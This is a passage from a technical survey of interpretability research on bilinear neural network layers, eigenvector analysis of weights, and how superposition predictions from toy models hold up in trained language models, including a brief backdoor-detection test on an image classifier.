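We can write any elementwise layer as f(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) is the factor by which the activation function scales each neuron. For ReLU, the factor is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Sharkey points out that this form doesn't help us understand the layer, because we have to run the layer on x to find m(x). In a bilinear layer, the factor is W₁x, which is linear, so we can calculate each feature's contribution to the factor separately.

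Suppose the input is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ. The output of a bilinear neuron is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ dᵢᵀBdⱼ

In a bilinear layer, the effects of single features and pairs determine the output for every combination of features. For 1,000 features, this takes a fixed list of 500,500 coefficients per output.

A ReLU neuron's output cannot, in general, be written as a sum of single-feature and pair terms. For example, with three features that are each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 0 when at most two features are active and 1 when all three are. A sum of single-feature and pair terms that is 0 whenever at most two features are active must also be 0 when all three are.

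Including products of three or more features doesn't solve the problem, because a tensor of any finite order computes a polynomial, and ReLU, GELU and SiLU aren't polynomials. ReLU is zero for all negative inputs, and GELU and SiLU approach zero for very negative inputs. A polynomial can do either only if it is zero everywhere. Polynomials can approximate all three functions over a limited range, but the error then depends on which inputs the layer receives.

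A ReLU layer can be described exactly, but this takes a separate linear map for each pattern of active neurons. Fifty neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a million billion. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that this piecewise construction entangles representations, so changing weights to suppress one behaviour risks damaging others. It also argues that these networks extrapolate poorly because they become linear outside the range of the training data. A bilinear layer's output grows with the square of the input, so it should extrapolate better only where the true function is close to quadratic.

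### Products shrink interference without removing it

A ReLU can set small interference to zero, but a product only makes it smaller. If both factors of a neuron read the same feature, and another active feature overlaps with it by 0.1 in each factor, the false signal is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The table compares this product with a linear readout and with a ReLU that has a bias of −0.1. When the other feature is active, its value is 1.

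| Feature being read | Other active feature | Linear | ReLU, bias −0.1 | Product of equal factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Overlap 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Absent | Overlap 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Absent | Overlap −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value 1 | None | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value 1 | Overlap 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Value 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The product suppresses weak interference on absent features but increases interference on a present feature from 0.1 to 0.21. The small errors on absent features also add up. If one active feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 10,000 absent ones, the total squared error on the absent features is 100 for the linear readout, 1 for the product and 0 for the ReLU. Ignoring the active feature altogether would also give a squared error of 1.

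The plain product can't separate an antipodal pair, two features with an overlap of −1, because squaring removes the sign. Adding a bias fixes this for features that are either on or off. If the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, the products h(h + 1)/2 and h(h − 1)/2 are 1 and 0 when only the first feature is active, and 0 and 1 when only the second is. But the first product equals h/2 + h²/2, so it roughly halves small values, as GELU and SiLU do, instead of squaring them. No other quadratic function maps 1, 0 and −1 to 1, 0 and 0, so no single product can both separate an antipodal pair and be flat around zero.

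Bilinear layers should allow superposition, though perhaps with different arrangements from those that ReLU favours. Sharkey suggested, but did not run, an experiment that could measure how much a network depends on superposition. If we add 1 to each entry of W₁x and penalise the size of W₁x, the layer stays close to linear, and varying the penalty would vary the amount of superposition it can support. The result would need careful interpretation, because the penalty would also restrict useful products unrelated to superposition, just as making a ReLU leakier can stop a network from computing an absolute value.

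### Shared neurons with readable interactions

A bilinear layer doesn't have to dedicate its neurons for us to read what it computes. Consider two neurons whose outputs the next matrix adds together:

½(x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

Each neuron on the left responds to all four features, and neither has a simple meaning. Two neurons that computed x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ separately would give the same total. Adding the matrices of the shared neurons cancels the unwanted products and leaves only the two interactions on the right. The sum is the same however the computation is split between neurons, so it doesn't favor the version with simpler neurons.

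This works because the four features lie on separate input axes. If the input itself holds more features than dimensions, the matrix still determines the interaction between any two of them, dᵢᵀBdⱼ. But to calculate it we need the feature directions dᵢ and dⱼ, which the tensor doesn't identify.

### Reading image classifiers from their weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the proposal into a method:

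1. Choose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5.
2. Add up the neurons' matrices, weighting each by the neuron's effect on that output. Call the symmetric part of the result Q.
3. Find the eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of Q. The output is then exactly Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².
4. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and examine them.

These steps use no data. Because Q is diagonal in the basis of its eigenvectors, each eigenvector contributes to the output independently of the others.

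Pearce and colleagues first tried this on classifiers with a single bilinear layer, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The score for the digit 5 had 512 eigenvalues, few of them large enough to matter. The eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5 in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly detected strokes that indicate another digit. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

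Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvectors with a known answer on a toy task from a public challenge, in which researchers had to work out how a classifier labelled MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if the image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data, a hint and several techniques. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. One eigenvector is enough for both cases because squaring the projection gives the same result for a pattern and its negative. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the earlier solvers, who had to analyse the original network, to which the method doesn't apply. The bilinear model also needed biases to learn the threshold between "true" and "false".

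In models trained without regularisation, some eigenvectors focused on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, which revealed overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like strokes. It is unclear whether noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, because the paper's main text reports a decrease but its appendix reports an increase.

Pearce and colleagues used the weights to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a wrong answer. They took the ten largest positive eigenvectors and computed a pattern that activates one but not the other nine. Adding such a pattern for the digit 3 to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a pixel-shuffled version, and the model classified many of the images as a 3. For a model without regularisation, they could confine the pattern to edge pixels that are blank in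 more than 99% of images. They needed no training and no runs of the model to find these attacks, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the classifier uses.

### Language models still need a dictionary of features

The output directions of a middle layer in a language model have no labels, unlike those of an image classifier, which correspond to classes such as "5" or "trousers". Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders to find candidate features for the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then used the bilinear tensor to find the interactions between these features.

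They analysed three transformers with bilinear MLP layers and ordinary attention:

| Layers | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 million | TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories (about 2 billion tokens) |
| 12 | 162 million | FineWeb, a collection of web pages (about 32 billion tokens) |
| 16 | 335 million | FineWeb (about 32 billion tokens) |

The smallest model contains a circuit that handles negation. One output feature becomes active after words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its matrix has strong interactions between features for negation and features that predict negative words. Each kind of feature has almost no effect by itself, so the output behaves like a logical AND.

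Its eigenvalues follow the same pattern as those of xy, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign give a product of two quantities. A negative-sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature increases the positive eigenvector's contribution, so the two no longer cancel. An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

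Pearce and colleagues also measured how well a few eigenvectors could predict activations across output features. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and with two it was above 0.75 for most features. They call the features surprisingly low-rank, meaning that a few input directions account for most of their behaviour. But a correlation of 0.65 explains only 42% of the variance, and one of 0.75 explains 56%. These figures also cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs.

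The low rank also depends partly on how well the dictionary describes the layer. In the largest model, training the sparse autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Another dictionary with similar reconstruction error could therefore make the same weights look more or less low-rank.

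Eigenvectors can't replace the dictionary, because they have to be perpendicular and features in superposition aren't. If an output adds the squared readouts of two features whose unit directions f₁ and f₂ have a dot product of 0.3, then Q = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ. Its eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalues 1.3 and 0.7, so each mixes both features. Pearce and colleagues accept that eigenvectors need not correspond to single features, and suggest decomposing the tensor into sparse parts that need not be perpendicular.

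### What a gate adds

Many current language models use gated layers, in which an activation function acts on only one of the two factors. The most common version is SwiGLU:

g(x) = (W₁x) ⊙ SiLU(W₂x)

A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU. With the SiLU, the layer has no exact tensor form because SiLU is not a polynomial. For small z, SiLU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4, so a neuron that computes a·SiLU(b) outputs about ab/2 + ab²/4 when b is small. The first term is bilinear, but the second involves products of three inputs, and higher-order terms follow. The output approaches ab for large positive b and zero for large negative b.

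A gated layer with a ReLU gate, called ReGLU, is easier to analyse. Each neuron is exactly bilinear when its gate is open and outputs zero when the gate is closed. For a given input, adding the matrices of the open neurons gives an exact quadratic form, but it holds only for inputs that open the same gates. A ReGLU layer can therefore remove interference completely by closing a gate, which a bilinear layer can't do. But because the open gates vary with the input, no single table of products describes the layer for all inputs.

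A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so it can move the layer's output only one way along its output direction. Gated and bilinear neurons compute products, which can have either sign, so one neuron can write two features in opposite directions, provided they rarely occur together. The negation circuit contains a nearly antipodal pair of features. The second feature makes negative words more likely after a negation, and its output direction has a cosine similarity of −0.975 with that of the first. This measurement doesn't show that individual neurons write both features.

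### Turning a gated model into a bilinear one

The swish function, z·σ(βz), equals SiLU at β = 1 and z/2 at β = 0. Gradually lowering β to 0 during training therefore makes the gate linear and turns the gated layer into a bilinear one. The table shows the effect on two gate inputs.

| β | Gate output for −2 | Gate output for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.54 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | 1.10 |
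| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A gate input of −2 lets little through at the start, but by the end it lets through as much as an input of 2, with the opposite sign. The rest of the network has to adapt to these signals.

Pearce and colleagues tested the procedure on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its gates and received the same additional training. This corresponds to a perplexity about 5% higher, and the difference was still shrinking. They had only enough computing power to try one schedule, which used about 0.01% as many tokens as the pretraining.

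The result suggests that SwiGLU models don't depend heavily on the exact shape of their gates, at least after some retraining. The bilinear copy may still work differently from the original, because the comparison measured only loss and the retraining may have replaced mechanisms that relied on closed gates. An analysis of the copy's weights would be exact for the copy but only a hypothesis about the original.

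Another approach is to keep a gate but choose a function that disturbs the analysis less. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes Signed Quadratic Shrink. According to the paper, bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than SwiGLU and need more data, while the new function matches SwiGLU in performance and data needs and preserves the structure that Pearce and colleagues found in the weights. With any gate that isn't a polynomial, however, the eigenvectors of the weights no longer give the layer's output exactly and are only a guide to it.

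### Stacks of bilinear layers

The eigenvector method analyses one layer at a time. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) extends it to networks made entirely of bilinear layers, called χ-nets. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so a network with L layers computes polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ. A constant input of 1 lets the network include lower-degree terms.

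The algorithm first rewrites each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular and passes the remaining factors on to the next layer. It then keeps only the directions between layers that matter most for the whole network's output. On a three-layer network for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it could remove about 70% of the dimensions between layers with no loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small loss.

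The network was simpler than it appears when each layer is analyzed separately. Interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the weight in the first two layers, so those layers were mostly linear. Most of the multiplication between non-constant inputs took place in the last layer, which effectively used about 13 input dimensions. Decomposing each layer separately gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the same points where the global method gave between 2 and 13. A layer can look complicated on its own because it computes many things that later layers ignore.

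Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but their own comparison shows a consistent gap:

| Number of layers | Accuracy of χ-net | Accuracy of ReLU network | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

A linear model reached only 23%, so the χ-nets recovered nearly all the benefit of a nonlinearity. ReLU networks kept improving with more passes through the data, while χ-nets sometimes didn't.

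The tensor form also lets us compare two networks directly. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarity score that equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. The score is the cosine similarity of the networks' tensors, adjusted because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The pair of shared neurons that computes x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ and the pair of dedicated neurons that does the same would score 1, although their weights differ.

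The score was tested with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off. An SVHN model learned to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. It did so on 96% of such images, while its accuracy on normal test images remained at 81%. The result for each measure was the average similarity among checkpoints from the same side of the change minus the average between checkpoints from opposite sides.

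| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images gave the clearest signal, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity uses no images. In effect, it compares the networks on random inputs from a normal distribution, so it also counts differences on inputs that would never occur. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components that cause it.

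### Bilinear autoencoders

Bilinear layers can also be used to analyse models that don't contain any. Each latent (learned unit) in a standard sparse autoencoder detects a single direction, so the autoencoder has to split a circle or a cluster across several latents. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), each latent is instead a product of two linear readouts. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a family of quadratic latents, some of which can cover several dimensions at once.

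These autoencoders reconstruct all the products xⱼxₖ instead of x itself. Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language model. In the first and most restricted version, each latent is the square of one linear readout. In the second, it combines a few squares, and in the third, it can be any quadratic form the network can build. Across the layers they tested, reconstruction was worst for the first version and best for the third. Most latents in the second version needed no more than five dimensions, while those in the third usually spread over many more. One latent they selected as an example grouped references to the United States, with separate clusters for the parts of "U.S.".

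The paper presents the approach as a natural fit for antipodal superposition, because x and −x give the same products. This is useful when the two directions represent one concept, for which a standard sparse autoencoder would need two latents. In the toy models, however, they represent two different features, and a single squared readout doesn't show which one is active.

Dooms and colleagues also prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions, but most of the gap comes from the choice of threshold. The proof compares inputs with (w·x)² above a threshold τ to inputs with w·x above the same τ. When τ is 0.5, the squared latent is active only if w·x is above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. A linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be active on half as many random inputs as the squared one.

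Individual latents weren't stable across autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty. They agreed by 15–50%, whereas the overall structures they captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. We therefore can't tell from the exact form of the latents which decomposition is right. Dooms and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether removing a latent changes the model's behaviour as its interpretation predicts.

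### High degrees and normalisation

The most obvious objection to deep bilinear networks is that their polynomials become enormous. Twelve bilinear layers give a degree of up to 4,096, so a complete list of the terms would be useless even if we could store it. Attention raises the degree further. Ordinary attention uses a softmax, which is not a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace it with the product of two linear attention patterns. The resulting attention layer has degree 5, a block that combines it with a bilinear MLP has degree 10, and six such blocks have degree 1,000,000.

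Nobody needs to write out the full polynomial, because both the χ-net algorithm and tensor similarity work through the network one layer at a time and never construct the global tensor. They can still require a lot of computation. The χ-net algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the width, so going from the 256 dimensions of the SVHN network to 4,096 multiplies the time per layer by about 65,000. Efficient calculation also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the network. The SVHN network was readable largely because its first two layers were almost linear, and Dooms and colleagues expect interactions across many layers to be harder to interpret.

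Normalisation is a second obstacle, since transformers usually divide each activation vector by a measure of its size, which isn't a polynomial operation. The χ-nets avoid this by dividing by a single average during training, which can then be merged into the neighbouring weights. Part of the analysis still holds when normalisation depends on the input, because multiplying the input of a bilinear layer without biases by c multiplies every product by c², leaving the relative strengths of the interactions unchanged. But in a residual stream, where several layers add their outputs, normalisation can change the relative strength of the layers' contributions from one input to the next.

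### How well bilinear models perform

At small scales, the loss in performance is slight. Sharkey cites experiments by Noam Shazeer with models of about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GELU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of layer in a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories:

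| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes over the training data. When both models trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappeared, because the bilinear layer is faster to compute. Pearce and colleagues note that better software for the gated layers could change this result.

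In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models with about 500 million parameters on FineWeb until they reached a loss of 3.0. Each combined either SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one, although its attention layers gave it about 10% more parameters.

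Riggs is unsure of the true difference but estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The bilinear variants did much worse in smaller models, but Riggs doesn't conclude that they improve with scale, because the training code had been tuned for a small model with softmax attention. The comparison also assumed that each step took the same time, although softmax attention ran much faster with its optimised software. The models also weren't entirely polynomial, because they normalised some quantities inside the attention layers.

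These are still small models, and the largest test, on TinyLlama, converted an existing model instead of training a bilinear one from scratch. Independent evidence is also scarce, since Thomas Dooms co-wrote the work on eigenvectors, χ-nets, tensor similarity and quadratic latents, and Riggs co-wrote the paper on tensor similarity. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (August 2026) counts only three substantive studies on interpretability and describes the area as one of the least developed it covers.

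Supporters argue that bilinear models could be useful even if they never match the best gated ones. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues see them as test beds for checking interpretations against exact algebra. Riggs suggests training small bilinear models for specific tasks where reliability matters more than general ability. Both uses require researchers to explain how a model works, but the most detailed explanation of a language-model circuit so far covers one layer of a model with 33 million parameters.

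## Which toy-model predictions hold in trained language models

Toy-model predictions are harder to test in language models, because researchers first have to find the features and can rarely confirm that they have found the right ones. Much of the evidence about individual neurons dates from 2023 and comes from models that are small by today's standards.

### Sparse features share neurons

Two-word sequences are a good test of whether rare features share neurons, because each one is rare and there are far more of them than neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied these sequences in Pythia, a family of open language models with GELU neurons. They trained linear probes limited to a few neurons each, and tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

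For 21 compound words such as "social security", some neurons in early layers seemed to respond only to the compound and not to either word in other pairs. When tested on much more text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated word sequences. Adding the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the three responded to few of the same sequences apart from that compound. The proofs about ANDs rely on the same averaging over shared neurons.

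Word sequences are unusually easy to store in superposition. Only one two-word sequence can end at a given position in the text, so the features for two different two-word sequences are never active together.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combined large input weights with strongly negative biases. They interpreted this as a sign of heavy superposition, since such a neuron can ignore partial matches. This evidence is ambiguous, however, because in the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, the neurons dedicated to single features were the ones with negative biases.

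Bricken and colleagues searched for features without choosing them in advance. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, then used a sparse autoencoder to express the neurons' activity in terms of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Its direction had large weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Replacing the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's loss reduction.

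The researchers chose the number 4,096, so it isn't evidence of superposition by itself. As a control, they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder. This autoencoder found many features for single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that gives reason for caution about such comparisons. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures.

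Interventions provide stronger evidence that the model uses a feature. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model predicted Arabic text less well. When they fixed features at high values, the model generated text that matched the features' interpretations.

### How loss depends on width

The output matrix of a language model has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If we treat tokens as features, we can count them and measure their overlaps directly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used this approach to test whether superposition explains why wider models have lower losses.

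The study began with a ReLU storage model of 1,000 or 10,240 features that differed in frequency. An active feature had a value between 0 and 2, and in most experiments an average of one feature was active per input. All errors had equal weight, so a feature mattered more only if it was more common.

Changing the weight decay varied the amount of superposition while the data and activation function stayed the same. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature direction, which removes rare features from the model. To produce strong superposition, the sign of the decay was reversed and the term was adjusted to pull every direction towards length 1. The model represented about as many features as it had dimensions under ordinary decay, and nearly all the features under reversed decay.

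With weak superposition, most of the loss comes from ignored features. It is approximately

L = (4/3) Σ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the ignored features and 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If there are many more features than dimensions, the loss is then proportional to 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. For frequencies that didn't follow a power law, the loss didn't follow one either.

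With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. In a model of width m, the squared overlap between two feature directions is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to a power of 1/m and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. If a few features were much more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), the loss fell faster than 1/m. At the same width, models with stronger superposition had lower losses.

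Liu and colleagues argue that neither the ReLU nor the biases affect the scaling law's exponent. The law therefore doesn't help us choose between activation functions, although the choice may affect how much superposition a model has.

For language models, the team measured overlaps and losses in four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to 72 billion parameters. Every token had a row of clearly nonzero length, although the vocabularies were much larger than the widths. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the losses on four text datasets with

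L = C/m^a + constant

The fit allowed a different constant for each combination of model family and dataset, but used the same C and exponent a for all of them. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results for the Chinchilla models was 0.88 ± 0.06.

Language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so the squared-error calculation doesn't apply directly. Liu and colleagues bridge the gap with an approximation. Suppose the model's final vector has length 1 and points along the row Wᵢ of the correct token. The loss is then

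ln[1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(Wᵢ·Wⱼ/‖Wᵢ‖ − ‖Wᵢ‖)]

When the overlaps are small, we can expand the exponential. The first-order term is the sum of the overlaps, which is attributed to tokens that can replace one another in a sentence and is assumed not to depend on the width m. The second-order term is the sum of the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax may also be one reason the language models represent every token without reversed weight decay. In the toy model, a feature with no direction can output zero. In a softmax without biases, a token whose row is zero has a score of 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax's denominator. The model can reduce this contribution by giving the token a direction that makes its score negative in most contexts. Another possible reason is that a model of width m has room for about m²/2 directions with small overlaps. At a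 width of 1,000, that is ten times a vocabulary of 50,000.

The exponent of 0.91 agrees well with the toy model, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the measured overlaps don't show that training arranged the tokens in any special way. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement must come from processing in the layers. They cite another theory in which loss is also inversely proportional to width, but because noise is averaged over many parameters. Liu and colleagues also didn't vary the amount of superposition in any language model.

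### Dedicated neurons for important features

In toy models, the most important features are the last to share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expected the language of a text to be important enough for a dedicated neuron, since it affects almost every prediction. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers of Pythia, that seemed to respond only to French text, Go code, or US patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text but hardly changed it on other languages.

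Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) reports the same trend for a French neuron and presents it as tentative evidence that larger models have fewer dedicated neurons.

A simpler explanation is that each neuron is a smaller part of a larger model. The larger model had about 44 times as many neurons, and removing one had an effect 40 times smaller. It could have had several neurons for different aspects of French, so removing one would matter little. Gurnee and colleagues describe such splitting for text in capital letters, where a large model might use separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. They found that larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied widely between features.

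Proving that a neuron is dedicated to one feature is also difficult. Judged by summary scores, one neuron seemed to identify the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but by raw count, titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which hardly affected the scores because they are rare among text that isn't a paper's title. Conversely, a feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" by combining dedicated neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer".

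Most neurons in the transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied didn't seem dedicated to any one thing. One team member rated neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which was which, using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't propose an explanation. The median feature scored 12, and scores above 8 indicated a fairly clear interpretation.

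Neel Nanda repeated the autoencoder experiment on a one-layer model with GELU neurons. About 4% of the features corresponded closely to one neuron, another 4% to between two and ten, and the other 92% were spread over many. The neuron axes were still statistically special, so GELU did create a privileged basis, even though very few features aligned with single neurons.

The toy prediction therefore holds for some broad and useful features. Researchers can't use it to predict how many neurons are dedicated to single features, because they can't rank all of a language model's features by importance.

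### Softer zero regions

In storage models with very sparse features, GELU and SiLU readouts led to less sharing than ReLU, probably because they let some interference through. If the same were true of hidden neurons, GELU language models should have fewer shared neurons than ReLU models.

In the Pythia models, many early-layer neurons responded to large numbers of unrelated word sequences, so GELU doesn't prevent features from sharing neurons. The middle layers also used GELU but appeared to have much less superposition, so the difference must come from something other than the activation function, such as the features each layer represents.

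Comparing the one-layer ReLU model with Nanda's GELU model can't isolate the effect of the activation function, because the two experiments used separately trained models and autoencoders. A better test would be to train several pairs of models that differ only in the activation function, then apply the same measure of sharing to every model. When Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the SiLU from TinyLlama's gates, they measured the change in loss but not in sharing.

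Firing rates are also hard to compare across activation functions. A ReLU neuron is inactive when its output is exactly zero, but a GELU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so its firing rate depends on the threshold chosen. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a ReLU neuron is active half the time. The absolute value of a GELU neuron's output exceeds 0.1 on 77% of these inputs, but exceeds 0.17 on only 39%. A small change in the threshold can therefore make GELU neurons appear either more or less active than ReLU neurons.

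The prediction may also not apply to hidden neurons at all, since GELU neurons with large input weights can behave almost like ReLU neurons. At an input of −3, for example, GELU outputs only −0.004. Gurnee and colleagues found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the early layers of Pythia.

### Neurons that fire one at a time

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could fire at a time, and neurons still represented multiple features. This also happened in models whose neurons usually fired alone. We might have expected each neuron to represent one feature, because superposition in a layer requires several neurons to be active at once, with each feature represented by a pattern of activity across them.

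The team explains this with a small example, a network with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. The network can give one set of probabilities when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't.

If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty when A is present, but has to divide the probability equally among the other three tokens when A is absent. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network can always narrow the choice to two tokens.

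| Feature present | Probability of the correct token if the neuron fires only for A | Probability of the correct token if the neuron fires for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Average squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a dedicated neuron, the cross-entropy is 0 for A and ln 3 for each of the other features, which averages to (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. With a shared neuron, it is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss, although the network can no longer distinguish A from B.

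The dedicated neuron and the shared neuron have the same average squared error, summed over the four token probabilities. For the dedicated neuron, the error is 0 when A is present and (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3 otherwise, which averages to 1/2. For the shared neuron, the error is always (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2.

The gap can be much larger with more neurons. Suppose there are 100 equally common features and exactly one of ten neurons fires on each input. If nine neurons each cover one feature, the tenth covers the other 91, and the average cross-entropy is 0.91 × ln 91 ≈ 4.1. If every neuron covers ten features, the average is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Squared error is 0.9 in both cases, because with equally common features it depends only on the number of groups the features are split into.

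Cross-entropy doesn't always favour sharing. A neuron that either fires or doesn't gives the most information when it fires on half of the inputs. In the four-feature example, if A is present on more than 40% of inputs and the other three features are equally common, dedicating the neuron to A gives a lower cross-entropy than sharing it between A and B. With squared error, dedicating the neuron to A is already better above 25%, so the two losses disagree between 25% and 40%.

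The example is simpler than a language model, where many features are present at once and neurons have graded outputs. But it shows that a model can avoid superposition and still lack dedicated neurons, and results from trained models are consistent with this. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture can't make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic. Their sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because they minimise squared error plus a sparsity penalty.

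### The cost of reducing superposition

In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, reducing superposition raised the loss. Language models show a similar pattern, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. SoLU by itself made models perform like much smaller ones. Adding layer normalisation restored their performance, but probably also allowed hidden features to return.

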